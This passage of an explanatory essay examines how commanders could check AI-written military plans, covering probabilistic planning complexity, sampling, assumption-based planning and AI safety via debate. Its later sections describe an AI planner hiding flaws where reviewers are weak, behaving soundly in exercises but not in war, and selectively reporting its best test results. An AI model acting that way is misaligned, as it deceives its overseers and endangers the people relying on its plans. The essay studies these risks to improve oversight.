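The researchers also tested a "council" in which five programs with different roles, such as intelligence and supply, each proposed a course of action for BLUE. RED responded to each proposal, and an adjudicator picked the best two and added actions to counter RED's strongest response. The final choice was a revised version in 76% of scenarios. BLUE's advantage was 0.509, which the researchers compare with 0.485 for the fixed plans. But RED drew only four responses to each council proposal, and the fixed plans had scored 0.490 against four draws. The revisions reduced the pressure from RED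 by 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.010), so they may not have reduced it at all.

Vidra and colleagues report that no military experts validated their benchmark's scores and that the planners in the experiment were simple random programs, not language models. During development, they also found that changing a scenario's framing had no effect on the plans, because the program stored the description without using it. They fixed this, but a headquarters could easily trust a testing tool with a similar fault.

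RED also chose its responses only from the types of action the researchers had programmed. The convoy's 40 bridges are a fixed list too, but a real enemy could leave them all standing and contaminate the fuel instead.

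## What happens when contingencies cannot all be listed?

A staff that had planned only for broken bridges would not be ready for contaminated fuel. Chance can cause surprises too, because trucks break down, rivers flood and radios fail without enemy action. A faster computer helps when the staff can list every event that matters but can't work through all the combinations, though it doesn't help if an important event is missing from the list.

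### Forty events the staff can name

Suppose the river crossing depends on 40 yes-or-no events, such as whether it rains on the first night and whether a radio relay works. Each happens by chance, independently of the others, and the staff know its probability. (An enemy who deliberately picks the worst combination is the problem of the previous section.)

The events can combine in 2^40 ways, or about 1.1 × 10^12. A computer could find the plan's chance of success by testing the plan against every combination and adding up the probabilities of those in which it works. At a million combinations per second, this would take about 13 days. With 60 events, it would take more than 36,000 years.

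Some plans don't need this calculation. If a plan fails whenever any of the 40 events goes wrong, the staff can multiply the probabilities that each goes right, as in the earlier example with five assumptions. But most plans contain alternatives that affect one another, so multiplying 40 probabilities doesn't give the plan's chance of success. For example, losing a bridge may not matter if the boats arrive on time, and late boats may not matter unless the river is rising.

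### Building a sand castle

Littman and colleagues studied such plans in 1998, using an example small enough to work by hand. Someone on a beach can either dig a moat or try to build a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 if a moat holds back the waves, and 1/4 if there is no moat. A failed attempt to build destroys an existing moat half the time, and a finished castle stays standing.

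The plan "dig, then build" succeeds with probability

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8.

To evaluate "dig, build, build", a checker can keep track of how likely each situation is after each step.

| After this step | Castle stands | Moat but no castle | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dig | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First build | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Second build | 9/16 | 1/32 | 13/32 |

The 1/8 in the third row, for example, is the chance that the digging worked (1/2), the first attempt to build failed (1/2) and the moat survived (1/2). The whole plan succeeds with probability 9/16.

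With only three steps, building three times is slightly better than digging a moat first, although the moat doubles the chance that an attempt to build will succeed. Three attempts without a moat succeed with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, compared with 36/64 for "dig, build, build". Few people would notice this by reading the two plans, even though the example has only two actions.

The method in the table works well as long as someone can list every situation. Littman and colleagues proved that a computer can then evaluate a written plan in polynomial time, while deciding whether a good plan of limited length exists is NP-complete. Checking therefore has the same advantage as it did for the convoy's route. But a world described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion situations, and the table would need a column for each. Planners instead use a compact description, which lists the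 facts and how each action changes them.

### Why one example no longer settles the question

Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete for compact descriptions. PP ("probabilistic polynomial time") is the class of yes-or-no problems of deciding whether more than half of a set of cases pass a quick test. The set can be exponentially large.

One passing case can prove a "yes" answer to an NP problem, and one failing case can prove a "no" answer to a coNP problem, but neither shows whether more than half of the cases pass. A checker who has found 500 billion passing combinations out of 1.1 trillion still doesn't know whether most of them pass. The problem stays in the same complexity class if the commander asks for an 80% chance of success instead of 50%.

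Even a short plan can be hard to check. The plan in the proof has a single action, which sets many facts at random, and the plan succeeds if those facts satisfy a list of conditions. To know whether it succeeds more than half the time, a checker has to know whether most combinations of those facts satisfy the conditions. Similarly, the success of an order that said only "cross at 2 a.m." could depend on all 40 events.

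Deciding whether some sequence of actions succeeds often enough is NP^PP-complete. The planner sets some of the facts, and chance sets the rest. A problem is in NP^PP if its "yes" answers have a short certificate that a checker could confirm quickly with the help of a machine that instantly answers PP questions. Here the certificate is the plan. NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including the convoy's problems with bridges.

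Littman and colleagues also mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems. They suggest that shortcuts developed for NP might therefore work on some PP problems.

### Running the plan 738 times

Commanders rarely need an exact answer, and an estimate is much easier to get. The answer to a PP question may depend on whether a plan's chance of success is exactly 50% or slightly above, a difference that would not affect a decision about crossing a river.

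A computer can draw each chance event at random, follow the plan and record whether it succeeds. Littman and colleagues note that a program can draw the outcome of an action efficiently, with the right probabilities, even from a compact description. After n runs, the share of successes estimates the plan's chance of success in the model. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows how many runs are enough:

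n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, both are 0.05 and n is 738. The number of events doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 runs are enough for 40 events or 4,000. If each run takes a second, the check takes about 12 minutes.

This is a good practical answer to the complexity results, but a staff that tests an AI-written plan this way should make its own runs. Suppose the AI system tried 1,000 plans that each had a 50% chance of success, tested each one 738 times and reported only the plan with the best result. Through luck alone, that plan would typically have a success rate of about 56% in those tests. If the staff ran it again with new random draws, the rate would probably fall to about 50%.

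Like random tests of bridge cuts, random runs can easily miss rare failures. If a plan fails disastrously once in 1,000 runs, 738 runs have a 48% chance of missing the failure. The staff needs about 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about three million if the failure happens once in a million runs. Whether this matters depends on the failure. A commander might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a delayed crossing, but not the same chance of starting a war with a neighbouring state.

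### Events the model leaves out

All these figures describe the sand-castle model, which includes waves but no dogs. If a dog tramples one finished castle in five, three attempts to build succeed about 46% of the time, but a million runs of the model would still give 58%, because an event missing from the model cannot occur in any run. The margin of error does not account for the missing event either, because it measures only random variation within the model.

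The question itself also becomes less precise. A computer could in principle check whether a list of routes survives every set of five cuts, because the cases are known. The problem of checking whether a plan survives "whatever happens" can't be assigned to a complexity class until someone specifies the cases.

In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz called the many small difficulties that upset military plans "friction". He compared them to the ordinary troubles of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey easily by evening. The next station has no fresh horses, or only bad ones. The traveller then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to arrive at all.

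Clausewitz observed that a battalion looks like a single piece on paper but consists of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay. Fog can stop a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. He thought chance produced incidents "upon which it was impossible to calculate". In the next chapter, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he also counted danger, physical exertion and the information available in war as parts of a general friction.

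A modern staff could reply that rain and fog are easy to list. It also doesn't need to name every cause of delay if it has records of how long tasks took in total. Suppose engineers in twenty exercises took, on average, one and a half times as long as planned to build a bridge. The staff can then allow seven and a half hours for a bridge planned to take five, without knowing what will go wrong. An AI system with access to the records could apply this useful check to every task in a plan. But exercises leave out most of the danger, which Clausewitz considered one of the greatest causes of friction, so delays in war may be longer. An average also gives little protection against a large event that never happened in the exercises.

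Clausewitz scorned theorists who had no experience of war. He compared them to swimming teachers who had never been in the water and could teach only what everyone knows, how to walk. He thought that the small circumstances that cause friction couldn't be properly described on paper, so an AI system may miss much of what a planner needs to know, even if it has learned from more written accounts of war than any officer could read.

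Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, wrote in *On Strategy* (1871) that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force. He explained that victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle. The saying he is famous for, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, is a less careful version of this claim.

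Moltke's observation suggests that a commander with one evening to review a plan should spend it closely checking the first night of the river crossing. A timetable for day ten depends on the results of battles that haven't happened yet. An AI system can easily write that timetable to the minute, but the extra detail doesn't make it more likely to be right.

### One branch can cover many causes

The branches and sequels in a plan are a partial list of contingencies. Six branches can't address 1.1 trillion combinations one by one, but a single branch can cover many of them. "If the southern bridge is down, use the eastern road" applies to every combination in which the bridge is down. It also covers causes nobody listed, because the eastern road may work just as well whether a flood, a bomb or an overloaded truck destroyed the bridge. A branch that begins "if the enemy bombs the bridge" covers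 only one of those causes. Reviewers should prefer branches that describe an effect on the plan over ones that describe a particular cause.

A branch can still fail if the event that triggers it also blocks the alternative. A flood that destroys the bridge, for example, might also cover the eastern road. Two branches might also need the same reserve battalion on the same day. Six branches form 15 pairs, so a staff can easily check each pair for troops, trucks and roads that both would use, but this check can't show whether these were the right six branches to write.

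### Checking what the plan depends on

A reviewer can start with the plan and ask what has to be true for it to work, instead of listing everything that could happen. Dewar, Builder and colleagues at RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, turned this idea into a method for the US Army in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). They worked on plans that looked up to 30 years ahead, where projecting current trends was unreliable.

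In their method, an assumption is a claim about the future that a plan rests on. It is important if the plan would have to change significantly were the claim false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make the claim false within the period the plan covers. Dewar's 2002 book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls important assumptions "load-bearing".

The method has five steps. Planners identify the load-bearing assumptions, work out which ones are vulnerable, and then prepare three things for those. A signpost is an event or threshold that warns that the assumption is failing. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold. A hedging action prepares for the possibility that it fails anyway. For the river crossing, the results might look like this:

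| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river stays low enough for boats | A gauge upstream passes a set level | Ask the dam operator to hold back water | Survey a second site with a slower current |
| The southern bridge can carry fuel trucks | Engineers find new cracks | Strengthen the bridge | Store three days' fuel north of it |
| The neighbouring state allows overflights | Its parliament schedules a vote | Negotiate a written guarantee | Prepare a longer air route |

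With this method, the staff can detect some events that nobody listed. The plan for the crossing also assumes that usable fuel reaches the brigade every day. If the staff tests a sample from each delivery, it may discover contamination even if nobody thought of sabotage. The staff has to recognise the assumption, but doesn't need to foresee everything that could make it false.

Recognising assumptions is the hard part, because planners leave many of them unstated. RAND's 2002 summary of the book *Assumption-Based Planning* traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders hadn't anticipated or had forgotten they were making. Kennedy's officials made such an assumption in 1961, when they still counted on a guerrilla fallback after the landing site had moved.

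Dewar and colleagues recommend finding a plan's unstated assumptions by asking what would make its choices sensible. For example, sending every boat across the river at 2 a.m. makes sense only if the crews can find the far bank in the dark.

Dewar and colleagues applied this method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine and found 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. Of the nine they published as examples, they judged in retrospect that only the unstated ones were arguably important. For instance, the draft stated that the Army would conduct joint operations with other services, but not that American long-range weapons would be effective. This was one document, and the researchers were judging the results of their own method. Still, a reviewer who reads only the list of assumptions at the front of an AI-written plan could easily miss the most important ones.

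They then had to decide which assumptions were vulnerable. They asked 16 military and policy experts to imagine waking up after sleeping for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's role. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter, such as whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions. The exercise discouraged the experts from simply extending current trends.

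Asking an AI system to list its plan's assumptions might produce far too many. Dewar and colleagues regard 2,000 as clearly too many, and recommend that planners involve the organisation's leaders whenever they shorten a list. They warn against dropping assumptions too early just because they seem safe. For example, the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once looked so unlikely that planners might have dropped it. If an AI system shortens its own list, the commander should at least be able to see what it removed.

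Nobody can certify that a list of contingencies is complete. Dewar accepts that planners can't identify every way a plan could fail. He suggests that planners present their list of load-bearing assumptions as all the ones they could think of, because this encourages a newcomer to add one that seems obvious.

The evidence that the method works comes mainly from the people who developed it. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two unstated assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, but he admits it is hard to measure how many surprises this prevents. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The company's head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

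The method also doesn't estimate a plan's chance of success, so it couldn't have assigned a probability to the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" in 1961.

### Do adaptable plans need less foresight?

*Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy* (2008), published by the American think tank CNAS, quotes Moltke's description of strategy as "a system of ad hoc expedients" that develops an original idea as circumstances change. On this view, a brigade that can respond well to surprises doesn't need to predict them all, so a commander shouldn't worry too much about what the plan leaves out.

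This is partly true, as the sand castle example shows. A fixed plan to dig twice and then build once succeeds 43.75% of the time. A more flexible plan is to dig up to three times, stopping as soon as there is a moat, and then build once. According to Littman and colleagues, this succeeds about 46.9% of the time and needs only 1.75 digs on average. Spare boats and a reserve battalion similarly help with many problems, including ones nobody has listed.

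But a commander who approves an adaptable plan has to check its capacity to adapt, which can affect how hard the check is. Littman and colleagues show that evaluating a plan with written branches is still PP-complete if the plan never repeats a step. If the plan can repeat steps until something happens, as in "keep attacking until the far bank is clear", evaluating it is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. Deciding whether a good plan of this type exists is also PSPACE-complete, so in this classification checking such a plan is as hard as finding one.

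A plan that repeats its steps can also look better than it is, because it may succeed too late. "Keep building until the castle stands" eventually succeeds with probability 1, but without a moat it needs 11 attempts to have more than a 95% chance of success. The brigade has to hold its crossing within fourteen days.

Some parts of the capacity to adapt are easy to check. Suppose the enemy's reserves can reach the crossing six hours after scouts first see them. If the brigade needs two hours to confirm the sighting, three to make a new plan and four to move its own reserve, that reserve will arrive three hours late. If an AI system cut the planning to five minutes, the brigade's reserve would still arrive five minutes late. A claim that AI makes a plan adaptable should therefore include the time needed to confirm the sighting and move the reserve, as well as the time needed to re-plan.

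Exercises can test how the brigade handles events it hasn't foreseen. An umpire has to think of each surprise, but the headquarters doesn't know what is coming. Handling thirty varied surprises well is some evidence that the headquarters will handle the next one, although the next one may be unlike any of them. When an AI system does the re-planning, it should take part in these exercises, and some of the surprises should cut its connection to the units, because a plan that relies on the system to adapt also relies on that connection.

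## Can critics and debate help a weaker checker judge a plan?

A second AI system could probably think of more surprises for an exercise than an umpire could. A commander could also use it as a critic of the plan itself, to find a flaw and show it to the judge.

As Christiano argued about software, a flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find. Suppose the river-crossing plan is 400 pages long, and the critic reports that the route on page 212 takes full fuel trucks, which weigh 26 tonnes each, over a bridge with a 20-tonne limit listed on page 37. To confirm the flaw, the commander has to read only two lines and look up the weight of a truck.

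But a critic rewarded for finding flaws will also report some that aren't real. The planner may answer that the trucks will cross half empty, and the critic may reply that half-empty trucks can't carry enough fuel for the tanks. The commander needs some way to decide when to end this exchange.

### Two AI systems argue before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed turning this exchange into a game. Two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his colleagues say people must test for each type of question.

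"AI Safety via Debate" uses the board game Go to show why a weak judge might be enough. A beginner can't tell whether a champion program has made a good move, but two copies of the program can play out the rest of the game, and the beginner can count the score at the end. Whether the move is good depends on an enormous number of possible games, but the beginner has to see only one of them, provided that both sides play it well.

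A debate should end when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind, not as soon as one side seems right. A commander who stopped after hearing that the trucks would cross half empty would have approved a plan that leaves the tanks short of fuel. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

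They also worked out what a perfect version of the game could achieve. They replaced the human judge with H, any polynomial-time procedure, and asked which questions H could settle as it received more help.

| Help the judge receives | Form of the question | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Does this route meet the deadline? |
| One answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Does any route meet it? |
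| An answer and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ2p | Does any list of fallback routes survive every set of cuts? |
| Polynomially many statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ... H | PSPACE | Can one side force a win in a game with a limit on its length? |

The planner writes the list of fallback routes, and the critic names the five bridges most likely to defeat it. The judge checks the routes against those five bridges and doesn't have to try the other 658,007 sets of five.

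### Forty rounds in place of a trillion tests

PSPACE also contains counting problems, such as finding how many of the 2^40 combinations of rain, radio failures and other events a plan would survive. A debate can settle the exact number by repeatedly halving the disputed set.

For example, suppose a plan depends on four events, and all 16 combinations of them are equally likely. The planner claims that the plan works in 11 combinations, but the true number is 10. The judge asks the planner to divide its 11 between the combinations with rain and those without. The planner answers 5 and 6. The true numbers are 4 and 6, so the critic challenges the 5. The planner must then divide the 5 between the cases where the radio works and those where it fails, and so on for the other two events.

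| Combinations in dispute | How many there are | Planner's claim | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Rain | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Rain, radio fails | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rain, radio fails, boats late | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain, radio fails, boats late, bridge up | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At each step, the judge checks that the planner's two numbers add up to its previous claim. At the end, the judge tests the plan against a single combination and sees it fail. If the planner's total is false, at least one of its two numbers must be false at every step, so the critic can always choose a half with a false number until only one combination is left. A planner whose total is true can answer truthfully throughout, leaving no error for the critic to find.

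With 40 events, the debate takes 40 rounds and still ends in one test. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect debaters always reach the right answer.

The theorem makes large assumptions. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which the critic in this example would need in order to know the true count at every step. They must also be evenly matched, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. The theorem also assumes that H never makes a mistake, though a tired officer might. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

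"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit a picture showed. Each revealed a few pixels to a third program, which judged the debate without seeing the rest. The honest program won 88.9% of six-pixel debates when the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer. This suggests that a headquarters could make an AI planner put its claims in writing before the critic speaks, and hold it to them.

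### Debaters with limited computing power

No real critic has unlimited computing power, so later work tried to do without one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In the simplest version, the planner writes out its whole argument, perhaps 2,000 steps long, and the critic names one step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

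In exchange, the planner must produce an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to plans. An AI system proposes a plan as the certificate, then argues step by step that carrying it out will have the desired outcome. Human judgement is the final authority in their mathematics, so if the debate works, the commander learns what careful people would have concluded after studying the whole argument. The Joint Chiefs' careful study in 1961 ended with "a fair chance", and a debate that reproduced that conclusion would have been just as vague about Cuban popular support.

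People also disagree with each other and with themselves, so the 2023 paper has a version for noisy judges. It requires that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right can have a K of about 100. If each step goes from certain to 99% likely, the probability that the whole argument is right falls from 100% to 37%.

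The number of human judgements is constant for a given K, but it grows with K² and can be large. The protocol as written needs about 20 million human opinions on the disputed step even when K is 1. Proofs of this kind are rarely meant to find the smallest number that would work, but a headquarters couldn't use the protocol as it stands.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) shows that a judge can settle any problem that efficient debate can decide without reading the whole debate. The number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, and the paper puts it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. One debater writes down every intermediate result of a long computation, and the other gives the address of a mistake. Identifying one of a million addresses takes 20 bits, since 2^20 is just over a million.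 The judge then reads three more bits, the result at that address and its two inputs, to check that step.

This paper again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It lists weaker debaters as an open problem, along with whether the judge can read so little in debates between real language models. Each step in the paper's setting is also a single logical operation on two bits. An officer who follows a critic's pointer in a military plan may instead arrive at the sentence "the enemy will not counterattack before day three", which is short but can't be checked just by reading it.

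### Flaws that neither side can find

A debate takes little work to judge only if the critic can locate the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people on both sides, mostly on physics questions, and found that the critic often could not. In *Debate update*, they describe what they call obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false answer. Both debaters know that it must contain an error, but neither knows where.

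A large number with no known factors illustrates the problem. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor is below some number X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate, since the judge could learn to distrust it. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no general way to tell those from honest ones.

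Suppose an AI planner argues for the river crossing in 300 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has about a 3% chance of finding it. The critic can say only that something is wrong somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound plan, and in either case the judge would probably find no error in the steps checked. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make its conclusion wrong. They believe many important decisions don't have arguments like that.

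They add that an expert may be rightly confident of something without being able to prove it to an outsider. An officer with thirty years' experience may see that a timetable is too tight long before finding the task that will run late.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol that changes who has to find the flaw. A "prover" divides its claim into parts, and an "estimator" gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a part where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that part until they reach a question that a person can answer.

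Suppose the prover divides a false claim into eight parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 1/8 chance of being false. Whichever part the prover challenges is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 1/8. If the prover splits that part in the same way, the error shrinks to about 1/64. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little from obfuscation, and the estimator wins when neither side can find the flaw.

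An honest prover can win only if it can answer every question its own argument raises and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. A crossing that needs all of ten conditions to hold has a ρ of 10, so a 5% doubt about each condition can leave up to a 50% doubt about the crossing. If the brigade has two crossing sites and either is enough, ρ is 1, and a 5% doubt about each site leaves at most a 5% doubt about the crossing. Debates of this kind would therefore favour plans with alternatives, which many officers would prefer anyway.

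The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. This is the safer mistake for a training method, but it could leave a commander who has to cross the river by Thursday with no accepted plan. The estimator's work also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, which is 64 for two parts and about 17 million for eight. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version's main theorem. Their corrected version is from July 2026, so few people have had time to test it.

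| Debate | What the honest side needs | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2018) | Unlimited computing power and an evenly matched opponent | To judge the last statement correctly |
| Doubly-efficient (2023) | A full argument that people could check | A fixed number of judgements, more if K is large |
| Prover-estimator (2025) | A stable argument whose every part it can answer | To answer one small question at the end |
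| Query-efficient (2026) | Unlimited computing power | A few bits, and a step that is simple to check |

### A dispute about fuel and a dispute about the enemy's reserve

Each of these debates ends in a question the judge can decide, so how much debate helps in judging a military plan depends on whether the dispute can be narrowed to such a question.

Suppose the planner claims that the tanks have fuel for fourteen days. The critic disagrees, and the planner points to 40,000 litres at a depot north of the river. The critic replies that the depot holds 28,000. The commander telephones the depot and asks an officer there to read the gauge, which the officer can do without understanding the plan.

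Suppose the planner claims that the enemy won't commit its reserve before day five. The critic points out that 60 fuel trucks moved south last week. The planner says that the enemy rotates its trucks every month, and the critic answers that earlier rotations involved about 20. A photograph can show how many trucks there were, but not what the enemy commander will do. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. The commander's decision is also hidden from both sides, and the commander may not have made it yet.

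The debaters could give probabilities, but a judge has to score those probabilities carefully. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a dishonest debater who says 99.99% when the right figure is 98%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the result, the overconfident debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano recommend a scoring rule that punishes false confidence more heavily. For a forecast about the enemy's reserve, though, the judge learns the result only after the battle has started.

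Debate also follows one line of argument at a time, while intelligence officers usually combine many weak signs. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which each debater reveals one true fact per round. An honest debater is sure to win if the question depends on no more facts than there are rounds, because they can reveal them all. If the enemy's decision depends on 30 facts and the debate has five rounds, the honest debater is no longer sure to win, and each side will reveal the true facts that help it most.

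A dishonest planner could also give a forecast that is plausible at each step but unlikely as a whole. For example, it could predict that an operation will go fairly well on each of fourteen days, with a 70% chance each day. The critic can't point to an implausible day, yet the chance of all fourteen going that way is 0.7%. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it open. A critic could respond with an equally plausible story that ends in defeat, but a dishonest critic could do the same to an honest planner.

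A debate about the reserve can still help. It may show the commander that the planner's forecast depends on a belief about truck rotations, which scouts could watch over the next three days.

### How well do real judges do?

The theorems describe ideal judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested real judges in five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technological development that few people know well. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

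| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% correct | 57.6% |
| People advised by one AI system | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people using weighted voting after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The people who read a debate improved by more than chance would explain (p = 0.028), but only from worse than guessing between two statements to being right 58% of the time. A commander wouldn't want to send a brigade across a river on a judgement that unreliable. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance (p = 0.068), but in most settings with AI judges, debate gave no gain like the one for people. A headquarters that used a cheaper AI system to judge debates between better ones couldn't assume that the debates helped it judge.

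In what researchers call consultancy, one AI system advises a judge and answers questions, much like an AI planner briefing a commander alone. Carro and colleagues found no benefit from it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments also found judges less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate, and in those with human advisers, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that these comparisons may be somewhat unfair to single advisers, since the experimenters often made them defend the wrong answer. An honest planner would brief better than that, but a commander can't assume that the planner is honest.

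Debaters can also exploit their judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which, in some debates, one debater used a cognitive bias to win the judge over. Only two of the eight judges who looked for inconsistencies in the arguments chose that debater, compared with 119 of the 188 who decided on other grounds. Eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge, but a commander loses nothing by doing it.

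The adversarial format of debate may be part of what makes judging difficult. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. A commander with one evening to check a plan may also find an agreed list of open questions easier to use than a transcript of an argument. But if both systems share an error, or an interest in hiding one, cooperation removes the opponent that might have exposed it.

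### Red teams

Armies already have human critics. A red team attacks its own side's plan, often by reasoning as the enemy would or by questioning the planners' assumptions. The Iran rescue mission went ahead without a red team. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a small office to argue against its own prevailing assessments.

A red team and a planning staff usually have similar training, so they come close to the evenly matched debaters that Irving and colleagues require. But their contest isn't zero-sum, because red-team officers may later need a job from the general whose plan they are attacking, and they gain little by being right about a disaster. The red team also has a few days to study a plan that took weeks to produce. If it stops a plan, nobody learns whether that plan would have failed, as with the landing at Trinidad.

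If an AI writes the plan, a human red team may no longer match the planner's skill. The team could still find the overweight trucks, but it might miss an error in a schedule that combines thousands of movements. The headquarters could instead use an AI critic as capable as the planner and have the red team advise the judge. A critic built on the same model as the planner would match its ability but might also share its blind spots.

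### An author that knows where reviewers are weak

A critic helps only with the flaws it can find, and an AI planner may produce mostly other kinds. It might do so on purpose, if it had some aim of its own and knew what its reviewers usually check. It could also happen without any intent to deceive if a developer trains the planner on its reviewers' decisions, since after enough training only the flaws that reviewers miss would remain. For example, if reviewers reject drafts with an obvious fuel shortage but approve drafts that rely too heavily on surprise, the planner would stop producing the fuel shortages but keep relying too heavily on surprise.

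The effect on approved plans can be large. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, half of them flawed, and reviewers pass 95% of the sound drafts and 10% of the flawed ones.

| | Flaws fall anywhere | Flaws fall where reviewers are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts passed (of 500) | 475 | 475 |
| Flawed drafts passed (of 500) | 50 | 300 |
| All approved drafts | 525 | 775 |
| Flawed share of approved drafts | 9.5% | 39% |

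In the second column, reviewers pass 60% of the flawed drafts, though they are no less careful than before and treat sound drafts the same way. The main difference they see is that they approve 78% of all drafts, up from 53%, which they could easily mistake for an improvement in the planner.

If f is the share of drafts that are flawed, m the share of flawed drafts that reviewers pass, and s the share of sound drafts that they pass, then

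flawed share of approved plans = f × m / (f × m + (1 − f) × s).

By the same formula, a better planner can make up for weak review. If only 10% of drafts are flawed and reviewers still pass 60% of those, 6.6% of approved plans are flawed, a smaller share than in the first column. A headquarters therefore needs to know how often its planner and its reviewers are each wrong, and it can't learn either from a sharp rise in approvals.

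### Is it enough to catch some flaws?

Christiano's case for delegating work to AI relied on a meaningful chance of catching each fault. Even the weak reviewers in the second column lend his case some support, because they catch 40% of flawed drafts. If a planner hid flaws in ten drafts, and each had the same independent chance of passing, all ten would pass only 0.6% of the time. A staff that reviews hundreds of routine plans in peacetime would probably notice that something was wrong with the planner, and could stop using it before a war.

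This doesn't help if the planner writes sound plans in exercises but a flawed one in the war, either deliberately or because the war is unlike anything in the exercises.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a flawed plan does. In the first column, reviewers approve 9.5 sound plans for each flawed one, so following their choices brings a net gain on average as long as a flawed plan loses less than 9.5 times what a sound one gains. In the second column, the limit falls to about 1.6 times. The harm from a bad delivery schedule for spare parts might stay under both limits. The loss of a brigade in a failed river crossing probably exceeds the lower one, and if the failure also leaves the road to the capital open, the harm exceeds both.

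A commander therefore needs to know which column describes the headquarters. A staff can estimate this by planting flaws in plans and counting how many the reviewers and critics find, as researchers did with the medical papers sent to the *BMJ*. But the staff can plant only flaws that someone has thought of, and its reviewers are probably best at finding those.

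## Can wargames and simulations test a plan in place of war?

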